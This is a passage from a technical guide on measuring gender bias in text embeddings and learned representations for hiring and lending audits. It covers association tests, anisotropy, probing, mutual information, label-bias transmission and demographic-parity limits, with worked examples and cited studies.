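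To remove the inherited part, the auditor can compare suitable with unsuitable people separately among women and among men, then average the two differences, which gives (2, 0). Comparing women with men separately within each outcome gives (0, 2). The adjusted score is the cosine between these two directions, which is 0. This score is better for judging what an encoder adds, but the adjustment relies on the labels being correct. If managers underrated women, it also removes the effect of their error from the score.

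Units also affect cosine scores computed on the original columns. In a loan file, income in dollars would determine almost the whole cosine because its values are so much larger than years of employment. The auditor has to put the columns on a common scale before comparing them with an embedding, and the choice of scale can change the score.

### Gender words and word frequency

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of gender words affects association scores. They scored 320 professions on the Google News vectors, using each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender word pairs separately. The pairs' agreement on whether a profession leaned male or female had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way under all ten pairs. On average, 69% of changes from one pair to another moved a profession's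 score by more than one standard deviation. The form of the target word also mattered. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

Using sets of words, as WEAT does, should reduce this noise, and Zhang and colleagues did not test sets. But a set's average still depends on which words it contains. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies in this field for using short word lists and for often omitting neutral words as a control.

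Association scores for newer encoders also depend on the choice of word pair. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, scored occupations on nine models, several of them commercial. In Cohere's model, "accountant", "lawyer" and "cleaner" were closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman". An auditor could therefore report a bias in either direction, depending on which pair they chose. Reporting results for many pairs would make the disagreement visible.

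Word frequency can create an association where none exists. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained two common kinds of word embedding on English Wikipedia and found that frequent words tended to look male. When they shuffled all the words in the corpus at random, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context, frequent words still looked male. This is probably because the gender words themselves differ in frequency, with "he" occurring 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. A common job title could therefore seem more male than a rare one just because it is common.

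Valentini and colleagues propose counting co-occurrences instead. Their measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a word's probability near words for women to its probability near words for men. For "architect" in the invented corpus, with rates of 300 and 360 per million, it is ln(300/360) = −0.18. On shuffled text, the measure leaned slightly male but did not clearly depend on word frequency.

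Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that simple counts can make nursing look male. Writers tend to mention what they find unusual, so "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". A count also describes only the corpus, so for an encoder it can be a useful check on an association score but not a replacement.

### A direction shared by every vector

In many language models, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found that the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.06 for word2vec (an older type of word embedding), 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2. A cosine of 0.95 between "engineer" and "man" would therefore be unusually high in word2vec but unusually low in GPT-2.

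The simplest way to add a shared direction to the worked example is to give all eight words the same third number. If that number is 10, every pair of words has a cosine above 0.98, and the score for "engineer" shrinks from 0.816 to 0.008. The effect size is still 1.76, because the scores and their standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

In real embeddings, a shared direction can affect some of the words in a test more than others. Ono and colleagues tried to correct for this by whitening the vectors. They subtracted the average vector, then rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in all directions. They ran ten WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's effect size changed sign on the science and arts test, from −0.54 to 0.81, and rose from −0.01 to 1.55 on a test of mental and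 physical illness.

It makes sense to report association scores for both the original and the whitened embeddings. For GPT-2, whitening brought cosines much closer to human judgements of word similarity, raising the correlation on one benchmark from 0.26 to 0.62. That is good evidence that the original cosines were a poor guide to meaning. The benefit was smaller or absent for models with less anisotropy, and whitening slightly reduced BERT's performance on sentence similarity. A hiring system's classifier normally receives the original vectors, so an auditor who reports only the whitened score is describing a representation that the firm does not use.

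### Comparing models and testing differences

Anisotropy also makes raw scores hard to compare between models. Rakivnenko and colleagues found that the largest female association was about 0.15 in Amazon's model (for "secretary") and about 0.035 in AI21's (for "nurse"). They conclude that Amazon's model is more sharply biased at the extremes. They may be right, but the same figures could arise if cosines varied more in that model. Yadav warns against such comparisons for biographies, where two unmodified base models had mean similarities of 0.38 and 0.78 for reasons that need not involve gender.

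Effect sizes put every model on the same scale, but they discard the absolute size of the difference in scores. If every word in X scored 0.001 and every word in Y scored −0.001, d would be 2, the maximum, just as it would if the scores were 0.5 and −0.5. The effect size mainly reflects how cleanly the two sets separate, so a trivial but consistent difference can produce a larger d than a large but uneven one. Reporting the unstandardised difference and the typical spread of cosines alongside d makes such cases visible, but doesn't provide a common unit of bias.

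Statistical tests can mislead when auditors count pairs of texts instead of people. An early version of Yadav's analysis treated every similarity between a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation, up to 290 million of them for one occupation. A difference of 0.0046 between two models then had a p-value of almost zero. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the pairs were not independent and the effective sample was far smaller. Yadav's corrected test compares the models using one score for each of 28 occupations. To estimate the uncertainty within an occupation, Yadav resamples biographies and recomputes the centroids. An auditor of tabular records should likewise resample applicants.

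Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people. A low p-value means that randomly dividing those words into two lists would be unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one observed. It does not measure how many applicants a system would treat differently. Whether association scores predict decisions at all is a separate empirical question.

### Why a score near zero proves little

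May and colleagues write that SEAT can "detect presence of bias, but not its absence", and the same is true of the other scores. One reason is that opposite associations within a set of words can cancel out. If the auditor in the worked example had put "engineer" and "nurse" in X and "mechanic" and "librarian" in Y, both means and d would be 0, even though no word's vector or gender association would have changed.

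WEAT's effect size also does not measure a lean shared by all the target words. Adding 0.9 to each of the four scores would make every occupation lean male, but d would remain 1.76. Schröder and colleagues call a shared lean "skew", to distinguish it from a stereotype that separates one group of words from another. Rakivnenko and colleagues found such a lean in Llama 2, which placed every occupation, including "construction worker", closer to the female words. Schröder and colleagues suggest reporting the average of the word scores as well as their spread.

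Gender can also shape how neutral words relate to each other. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of its similarity with "softball" to the gender direction. A test that compares occupations only with words such as "she" and "he" does not measure this association.

Removing the gender direction may not be enough either. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Gonen and Goldberg found that words still fell into their old male and female groups after this correction. Schröder and colleagues object that the correction may have been incomplete, or that the groups may reflect other differences between occupations that coincide with gender. In both cases, the groups could still be told apart despite low projection scores.

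A centroid score computed on embeddings of applicants' records can completely miss the gender information they contain. Suppose an encoder gives each person one number: 0 for every man, 1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half, with the same split among suitable and unsuitable women. Both genders have a centroid of 0, so there is no gender direction to measure. Yet a rule that labels everyone with a 0 as a man and everyone else as a woman would always be right.

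## Testing how well gender can be recovered from a representation

A probe can find gender information that a centroid score misses, because it learns from examples instead of comparing averages. It doesn't need lists of gendered words, so it works on loan records as well as résumés. But it measures only how well gender can be recovered, which doesn't necessarily lead to unequal decisions, as the sports-team example showed.

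### Comparing a representation with its input

A probe's score on a representation means little by itself. In the Adult census data, the other columns predict gender with an AUC of 0.93, so the same score on an embedding of those columns would be no evidence against the encoder. The auditor needs two probes, one for the encoder's input and one for its output:

1. Remove the gender column from the input and set aside some people for testing.
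2. Train one probe on the remaining people's raw features and another of the same type on their vectors, tuning both with equal care.
3. Compute both AUCs on the test group.
4. Repeat with other random splits and seeds, then report the average difference between the AUCs and how much it varies.

Testing on new people matters especially for embeddings. If 200 applicants have vectors of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of genders to them, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training data doesn't show whether the embedding encodes gender. Long vectors also make it hard to give the probe on the original form and the probe on the embedding equal capacity. Counting the intercept, a linear probe has 21 weights for a form with 20 columns but 1,001 for the embedding. The auditor can limit both probes by penalising large weights, and choose the strength of each penalty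 without using the test group.

The raw-feature probe must receive all of the encoder's input. If the encoder gets the whole résumé and the probe gets only the columns of the form, the embedding may score higher simply because it draws on more text.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of women and men. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied a version of the COCO photograph collection with 16,225 images of men and 6,601 of women. Always guessing "man" would be right 71% of the time, so they trained and tested their probes on equal numbers of each, which lowers the accuracy of guessing to 50%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the mix, although a test set with few women still gives a noisy estimate.

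Small differences in probe accuracy can depend on the random seed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) probed two layers of ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. Accuracy was higher on the first layer with one seed (97.48% versus 97.31%) and on the second layer with another (97.48% versus 97.38%).

### Simple and powerful probes

Whether gender can be recovered from a representation depends partly on the probe. For the encoder that outputs 0 for men and 1 or −1 for women, a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.5, because the women lie on both sides of the men. A small decision tree has an AUC of 1.

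Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the best-performing probe available. Their target is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector Z reduces uncertainty about gender A:

I(A; Z) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about gender before seeing the vector, and equals 1 bit when there are as many women as men. H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it, and the mutual information is the difference between the two. Apart from sampling noise, a probe's average prediction error in bits can't be lower than H(A | Z), so any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Other researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the vectors encode. Pimentel and colleagues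 consider the distinction between learning the task and revealing what the vectors encode a false one.

I(A; Z) is only part of what matters for an audit. A firm that uses a linear classifier needs to know what a linear model can extract, while someone who publishes an encoder should worry about every kind of classifier. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) treats the type of probe as a hypothesis about how the vectors encode a property, which seems right here. Reporting results from both a linear and a more flexible probe takes little work.

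The choice of probe sometimes makes little difference. When Wang and colleagues predicted gender from an image model's output, a one-layer probe was right 68.8% of the time, and larger probes trained on the same data were right between 70.5% and 71.0% of the time. The choice matters more once someone has tried to remove gender from the representation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used Adult and two other datasets to test representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks. Other families could usually extract more of the attribute than the one used in training. An auditor should therefore also test a "gender-free" encoder with types of probe other than the one its developers trained it to defeat.

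### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy but need very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov measure this difference by description length. For example, a sender might know the genders of 200 applicants and have to transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the applicants' vectors. Without a probe, each gender takes 1 bit. With a probe that assigns probability p to the true gender, it takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none.

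In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block at full cost. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(genders in the next block | their vectors, probe trained so far)

Here t₁ is the number of people in the first block and K the number of categories. Suppose the costs are as follows:

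| Applicants | Bits per person, original columns | Bits per person, embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 21–40 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 41–80 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 81–200 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 92 | 72 |

Both probes predict equally well by the last block, so comparing their final accuracy might show no difference. But the embedding's shorter code shows that gender is easier to learn from it. This matters to a firm with few past applicants, because its downstream classifier also has to learn from a small sample.

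Voita and Titov tested description length on a task in which they gave each distinct word a random tag. A probe on ELMo's lowest layer predicted the random tags with 96.3% accuracy and real parts of speech with 93.7%. Description length was lower for the real tags, as it should be, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while description length never did.

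They also replaced ELMo's trained upper layers with random ones. In the first of these layers, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. A random encoder would be a useful control for gender too, since it shows how much a probe can recover just because the network passes its input along. Description-length probes are still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers using them must still choose a type of probe.

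### The data processing inequality

An encoder that sees only a person's record X cannot produce a vector Z with more information about that person's gender than X contains. This is the data processing inequality:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

The best rule for guessing gender from a record X is at least as good as the best rule for the vector Z, because anyone who has X can compute Z by running the encoder. Any rule that works on Z can therefore also be used on X.

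Training the encoder on other text does not change this. An encoder may have learned from the web that most members of netball clubs are women, which helps it interpret Ana's résumé but adds no further fact about Ana. Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a language model such as BERT gives every sentence a unique vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentences. They conclude that probing the vectors for "information" may be pointless without a definition of how easy it is to extract.

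A probe may well score higher on an embedding than on the raw input despite the data processing inequality, which applies to the best possible rule and not to a probe trained on limited data. A probe trained on 200 résumés may never learn that "netball" suggests a woman, but the encoder's vectors may already place the word near others associated with women. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that a measure of information that accounts for limited data need not obey the inequality.

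Xu and colleagues define usable information for a chosen family of predictors, V:

I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z)

H_V(A | Z) is the lowest average error, again in bits, that any member of the family can achieve with the vector, and H_V(A) is the lowest that any member can achieve without it. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle contains all the information in the plain text, although a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes much of that information usable without adding any.

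The same can happen with gender if the numbers 0, 1 and −1 are a column in the record and an encoder drops the minus sign. The total information about gender stays at 1 bit, but the information a logistic regression can use rises from 0 to 1 bit, and its AUC rises from 0.5 to 1. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such a step as making existing information more usable without creating any, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information in total but little that is linearly usable.

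Subtracting the result of a probe on the baseline from that of a probe on the embedding can hide what the embedding adds. Suppose the columns of a form provide 0.30 usable bits about gender, the embedding 0.25, and the two together 0.45. Subtraction gives −0.05, which wrongly suggests that the embedding adds nothing. Hewitt and colleagues compare a probe on the baseline alone with a probe on the baseline and the representation together, which here shows a gain of 0.15 bits. This method, called conditional probing, suits a firm that plans to add an embedding to its existing columns, while the simple difference is more relevant if the firm plans to replace them.

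### Changing the weight of gender and losing other information

An encoder can also make a classifier rely more on gender without changing how well a probe can recover it. Many classifiers penalise large weights, so they make more use of a feature whose values are large. Suppose men's past ratings average two points more than women's, and the only feature is 1 for men and −1 for women, with equal numbers of each. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of λ times the squared weight. If an encoder multiplies the feature by s, the predicted gap between men and women is

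2 × s² / (s² + λ)

With λ = 1, the gap is 1 point for s = 1 and 1.98 points for s = 10. A probe has an AUC of 1 in both cases.

Encoders can also discard more legitimate information about one gender than the other. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a payroll job, and anyone with either of two equivalent certificates is suitable. Ten women and 50 men hold certificate A, while 30 women and 10 men hold B. The encoder preserves information about A but discards information about B. A classifier that uses the original columns can select all the suitable people. If a classifier uses the embedding and selects only people whose certificate is preserved, it selects 10 of the 40 suitable women and 50 of the 60 suitable men, an equal opportunity gap of −0.58.

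Comparing gender probes would not expose this fault. The best AUC for predicting gender is 0.73 from the original columns and 0.70 from the embedding, which looks like a small improvement. The auditor should also train probes to predict suitability, then compare their performance on women and men. Here, the probe trained on the embedding would miss most of the suitable women.

### Probes of a tabular foundation model

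*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compares raw features with learned representations of tabular data. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it can predict the labels of other rows without further training. The researchers used census records from Alabama, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000.

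Probes predicted sensitive attributes with an average AUC of 0.783 from the raw features and 0.746 from the embeddings of nanoTabPFN, a small tabular foundation model. The ordinary encoder made the attributes slightly harder to recover but kept most of the signal. FairTFM has a second output that predicts the sensitive attribute, and training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction harder. At the strongest setting, the probe's AUC fell to 0.542, close to guessing. At a much milder setting, the AUC for predicting income fell only from 0.834 to 0.805.

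These averages combine gender, race and age, so they do not show how recoverable gender was. The standard deviation for nanoTabPFN is 0.10, but it mixes variation across the three attributes with variation across three random seeds, so it is little help in judging whether the drop of 0.037 is reliable. It is also unclear whether the probe was linear. The results caption calls it linear, but the text names XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. If it was linear, a more flexible probe might recover considerably more information from FairTFM.

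### Dataset leakage and model leakage

In an earlier comparison, Wang and colleagues used labels instead of raw features as the baseline. Dataset leakage is how accurately a probe can predict the gender of the person in a photograph from the photograph's correct labels, such as "plate" or "cooking". Model leakage is how accurately a probe can predict gender from an image model's output for the same labels.

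A model's labels contain many errors, and random errors would make gender harder to recover. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's, as measured by F1, a score that counts both missed and false labels. They use "bias amplification" for the difference that remains in how well gender can be recovered from the two sets of labels. They tested models that label objects in COCO and actions in imSitu, another image collection, then repeated the tests on subsets in which each label occurred about equally often with women and men.

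| Images | Dataset leakage (%) | After adding errors (%) | Model leakage (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing the labels removed most of the dataset leakage but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. For instance, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may use them as a cue for "cooking", and children appear more often with women.

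A model's predictions can reveal more about gender than the labels do without contradicting the data processing inequality, because the model's input is the photograph, which shows the person. However, the probe for dataset leakage received yes-or-no labels, while the probe for model leakage received the model's unrounded scores. Scores of 0.95 and 0.55 for "plate" both mean yes, but they may come from different kinds of picture, so some of the amplification may be due to the extra detail in the scores. An auditor comparing a hiring model's predictions with past decisions should put both in the same form.

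### Representation-level bias

Li and Abd-Almageed (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, put recoverability on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing mutual information by entropy:

representation-level bias = I(Z; A) / H(A)

A neural network estimates the numerator, mutual information, by learning to distinguish true pairs of a vector and a person's sex from mismatched pairs. For a model trained on photographs of celebrities, mutual information was 0.636 and entropy was 0.667, so the score was 0.954. These figures use natural logarithms, for which an even split has an entropy of 0.693. Knowing a person's vector therefore removed about 95% of the uncertainty about their sex. The best of four debiasing methods lowered the score to 0.829.

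The division makes datasets with different mixes of women and men easier to compare. But the score has no baseline for the input, and a photograph of a face may reveal sex almost perfectly. Calling the result "bias" is therefore misleading unless the auditor also estimates the score for the raw data. The network's estimate is also a lower bound, so a score near zero may mean only that the network failed to find the pattern.

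Li and Abd-Almageed argue that ordinary probes are unreliable because they find correlations even in unrelated data. When they shuffled the sex labels, their score dropped from 0.874 to almost zero, while a simple probe still had a reported test accuracy of 92.3%. No probe should predict randomly shuffled labels that accurately for new people. The experiment probably had a flaw in how it separated training from testing, so the result is weak evidence against probes in general.

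### How recoverable gender transmits label bias

Recoverability matters when the labels are biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows that a model then passes on the bias in proportion to how strongly its representation responds to signs of gender.

Let Y be an applicant's true score and B the error that a biased assessor adds, which averages b_m for men and b_f for women. Let π(Z) be the probability that an applicant with vector Z is a man. If the error depends only on gender, the best prediction of the biased score is

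E[Y + B | Z] = E[Y | Z] + b_m π(Z) + b_f (1 − π(Z))
= E[Y | Z] + b_f + (b_m − b_f) π(Z)

Now make a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The term b_f cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other, which leaves

bias = baseline bias + (b_m − b_f) × average change in π

The baseline is the difference between the two predictions that would remain if the model had learned from true scores. If assessors add b points for men and subtract b for women, b_m − b_f is 2b. If b = 1 and π is 0.95 for the male version of an application and 0.05 for the female version, the assessors' bias adds 2 × 1 × 0.90 = 1.8 points to the difference. If changing the cues had no effect on π, the bias would add nothing.

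Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored them from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as true, then added random errors that raised men's scores by b on average and lowered women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5. They embedded the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts with a commercial OpenAI model, kept 250 numbers for each type of document, and added some structured data but no gender column. They then predicted each applicant's score using a ridge regression trained on other applicants.

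Gender could be recovered almost perfectly from the text embeddings, with an AUC of 0.996. Switching an application from female to male cues raised π by 0.912 on average. The baseline bias was −0.67 points, so the model slightly favoured female versions even when trained on the original scores. The last column below applies the formula to the study's values, and the other two show what the results would be if responses to gender cues were weaker and the baseline stayed the same.

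| Advantage for men, b | No change in π | Change of 0.5 | Change of 0.912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| 2.5 | −0.67 | 1.83 | 3.89 |

The measured bias matched the formula almost exactly. In a simulation that admitted the top 20% of applicants, women's share of the class fell almost to zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women.

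The negative baseline shows how an encoder can introduce bias by losing information. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something that affects admission scores and is correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. When they added features describing applicants' academic records in more detail, this bias almost disappeared. They suggest the same mechanism may explain why an Amazon hiring tool penalised the word "women's". People usually attribute that penalty to biased hiring records.

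Removing gender cues before embedding the documents lowered the AUC for recovering gender from 0.996 to 0.812, still well above chance. Swapping the cues can no longer change the prediction, so the swap test measures zero bias. But by the same algebra, label bias adds 2b times the difference between men's and women's average π to the gap in predicted scores between real men and women, and that difference is not zero if gender is still recoverable. An auditor should therefore run a probe as well as the swap test.

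As an alternative, the researchers built a rubric embedding, which contains only features that experts consider relevant. They worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures: 335 of academic performance, 39 of recommendation letters, 14 of essays and 8 of work history. Language models then scored every application on these measures. Swapping gender cues had almost no effect on the rubric model's predictions. Of the methods compared, the rubric model selected the most gender-balanced and best qualified class at every level of label bias. It predicted the original scores better than the ordinary embeddings did, but was worse at predicting the biased ones.

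The test's design explains part of that success. The officers' scores served as the truth, and the officers assess applicants largely on what the rubric measures. This gave the rubric an advantage it might not have if the truth were, say, later job performance. The errors were also artificial and depended only on gender. The simple formula no longer holds if real assessors underrate women with career breaks in particular.

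Isley and colleagues acknowledge further limits. A good rubric takes time and expertise to build, and it omits group-specific information that may be useful, as in some medical predictions. Biased labels can also distort the weight of a legitimate feature. If women do more public service and assessors underrate women, a model may learn to undervalue public service. Swapping names and pronouns would not reveal this, because the record of public service would be the same in both versions.

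## Demographic parity and other metrics that depend on the classifier

A demographic parity gap depends on the whole decision system, so it can change while the representation stays the same. Suppose an encoder gives each of 100 women and 100 men two numbers. The first is 1 if the person has unbroken employment, and the second is 1 if the person has a recent qualification. Otherwise, each number is 0.

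| Vector | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 20 | 20 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 40 |
| (0, 1) | 40 | 10 |
| (0, 0) | 30 | 30 |

The firm scores people by a weighted sum of the two numbers and invites everyone who reaches the threshold.

| Weights | Threshold | Women invited | Men invited | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | −0.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | +0.30 |
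| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only one of these rows might conclude that the encoder was biased against women, biased against men, or unbiased.

The first two rows differ only in their threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) criticises the parity gap for depending on the threshold and proposes comparing the groups' whole score distributions instead. One of its measures, ABCC, is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. For scores from 0 to 1, it equals the average absolute parity gap over all thresholds. The classifier with weights 0.8 and 0.2 has a gap of 0.30 for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and no gap elsewhere, so its ABCC is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18.

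ABCC still depends on the classifier. With equal weights, the classifier gives women's and men's scores the same distribution, so ABCC is zero. That classifier also meets the standard in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020), which requires parity at every threshold. Yet a probe could predict gender from the same vectors with an AUC of about 0.73.

### What to hold fixed and what to average

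Each encoder needs its own classifier weights, because the numbers the two encoders output mean different things. The auditor can therefore keep fixed only how the firm builds the classifier (the type of model, the training labels and the tuning procedure), not the classifier itself.

When a classifier is trained together with its encoder, either could be responsible for a small gap, which makes the comparison harder. In *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), researchers trained an encoder and a classifier jointly to reduce disparities, then froze the encoder and replaced the classifier with a new one trained only for accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points on five datasets. On a collection of celebrity photographs, two disparity measures changed by 2.0 and 1.5 points, which was little compared with the original reductions. Most of that improvement therefore came from the encoder,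 at least for the kind of classifier they retrained.

Using the same numerical threshold for both systems may not be a fair comparison either, because one of them may give everybody higher scores. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, found this problem even without changing the model's training. They used a 24-billion-parameter language model to predict employment from census records. Switching to a serving setup that uses FP8, a low-precision number format, raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. The parity gap between women and men fell from 0.057 to 0.042, so the system passed an audit with a tolerance of 0.05, although this pass was within the range of sampling error. When Zhang and Chu selected as many people as before, the system failed again. Comparing encoders at the same number of invitations, preferably at several such numbers, avoids this problem.

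Chance in training also affects these metrics. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), models trained on different samples of the same data had similar overall error, but their error rates for particular groups could vary widely. As with probes, an auditor should therefore repeat the training with other seeds and splits, and report the average gap and its spread. If the gap varies more between runs than between encoders, an auditor can learn almost nothing about the encoders from a single run of each.

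Finally, the population has to be held constant, because the same encoder can produce different parity gaps on different populations. Parikh and colleagues trained an encoder to give two groups the same distribution of vectors, using data in which the groups had equal base rates (the share of people with a positive recorded outcome). The parity gap was 0.02 on similar data, but 0.19 when they tested the same encoder on data with 75% of one group's positive cases removed.

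*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that a representation that tells any people apart cannot guarantee parity for every classifier in every possible population, because there could be a population in which most women have one vector and most men have another.

### Two proofs about identical distributions

Within one population, a guarantee is possible. If women's and men's vectors have the same distribution, every classifier that uses only the vectors satisfies demographic parity:

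1. Such a classifier, together with its threshold, accepts some set S of vectors and rejects all others.
2. A woman's chance of a favourable decision is the chance that her vector is in S, and the same holds for a man.
3. Identical distributions give women and men the same chance of having a vector in S, whatever S is. Their selection rates are therefore equal.

Parikh and colleagues call this condition marginal invariance. Their second condition, class-conditional invariance, requires identical distributions only among people with the same recorded outcome. Applying the three steps to people with positive outcomes shows that women and men have equal true positive rates. Applying them to people with negative outcomes shows that the false positive rates are equal too, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

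A single classifier can have no parity gap even when the distributions of women's and men's vectors differ, as the equal-weights classifier does. But if the distributions differ at all, women's vectors fall in some set S more often than men's, and a classifier that accepts exactly the vectors in S will have a gap.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, work out how large that gap can get:

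largest parity gap = 1 − 2 × BER

The balanced error rate (BER) is the average of the share of women whom the best possible gender predictor mistakes for men and the share of men whom it mistakes for women. The formula holds because any decision rule can be used as a gender predictor by reading "accept" as "woman". In the example, predicting "woman" only for the vector (0, 1) is wrong for 60% of women and 10% of men. No other predictor has a lower average error, so the BER is 0.35. The largest possible gap is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30, which two of the classifiers in the table reach.

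How well gender can be recovered from a representation thus limits the parity gap but does not determine it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a similar limit for an optimal adversary, a model trained to predict gender while the encoder is trained to prevent it. A weaker adversary or probe may underestimate the limit.

### What parity costs in errors

When base rates differ, equal selection rates force some errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, start from one group at a time. If 60% of men are suitable and the firm invites 50% of men, it must wrongly reject at least 10% of them. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. Let s be the selection rate that parity makes the same for both groups, e the error rates and π the base rates. Then

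e_w + e_m ≥ |s − π_w| + |s − π_m| ≥ |π_w − π_m|

In the invented firm's file, the two groups' base rates are 0.40 and 0.60, so under demographic parity their error rates sum to at least 0.20, and at least one of them is 0.10 or higher. If parity holds only approximately, the minimum sum falls by the remaining gap between the groups' positive prediction rates.

This bound is only a minimum, and an ordinary classifier may already make more errors than it requires. On the Adult census data, where the base rates differ by 0.197, Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network had error rates that summed to 0.275. When they trained the encoder against an adversary, nearly all the improvement in parity came with a small increase in error. A fairly strong penalty cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the sum of errors only to 0.295. A penalty ten times stronger cut the gap slightly further, to 0.028,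 but raised the sum to 0.360.

Combining parity with equalized odds is harder. If women and men have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), then

parity gap = (π_w − π_m) × (TPR − FPR)

When base rates differ, the gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means that suitable people are no more likely to be invited than unsuitable ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) similarly proves that a representation that satisfies both kinds of invariance has no predictive value when base rates differ.

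They also show that a useful system must have some minimum amount of unfairness. The parity gap plus the larger of the absolute differences in TPR and FPR between groups must be at least the base-rate difference times TPR − FPR in either group. The invented firm's original system had a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10 for women. Keeping that difference of 0.60 would require a total of at least 0.12. The system's actual total was 0.46, so the theorem leaves room to reduce it considerably.

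### Aligning women's and men's vectors

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two collections of chest X-rays. For the tabular data they used normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that can reshape one group's distribution to match another's. Two of the datasets concern income and credit. These are Adult and a Taiwanese dataset that records whether credit-card customers defaulted. Both gaps below are absolute values.

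| Dataset | Encoder | AUC for gender | AUC for outcome | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Marginal alignment | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Class-conditional alignment | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Taiwan | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Taiwan | Marginal alignment | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
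| Taiwan | Class-conditional alignment | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

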